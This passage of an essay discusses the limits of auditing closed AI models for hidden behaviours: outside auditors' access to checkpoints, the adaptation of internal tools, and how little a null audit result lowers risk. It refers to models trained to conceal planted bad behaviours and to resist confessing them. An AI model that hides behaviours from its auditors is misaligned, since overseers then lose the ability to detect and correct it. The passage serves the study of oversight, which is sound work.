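Outside auditors need the developer's cooperation to steer a closed model, and some are getting it. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they can receive model checkpoints and training data when an assessment needs them, and that researchers from the company Goodfire will analyse the models' internals. He adds that this is less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

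Auditors can also lose access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (ITPro, 2026) relays reports that the UK institute would not be allowed to test several new models before release, because the White House wanted American authorities to test them first. An audit that depends on steering needs such permission, whereas one based on prompts can at least begin without it once the model is public.

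Internal tools also take work to adapt. The best layer and steering strength vary between models, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their sparse autoencoder and activation oracle in several stages before an agent could use it. They tuned their tools only on models with the milder training against confession, which may partly explain why the internal tools did worse on the others. A developer auditing a new model would also have to adapt the tools, but without a planted behaviour to tune them against.

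The greatest danger is that people take an audit that finds nothing as evidence of safety. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden bad behaviour, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the audit would find the behaviour 58% of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench, finding nothing lowers the chance to 4.5%. If it would find the behaviour only 22% of the time, the average for the hardest group of models, the chance falls only to 8%. Prompting has this problem too, but it is easier to overlook with steering and probing, because examining a model's internals seems more thorough than talking to it.
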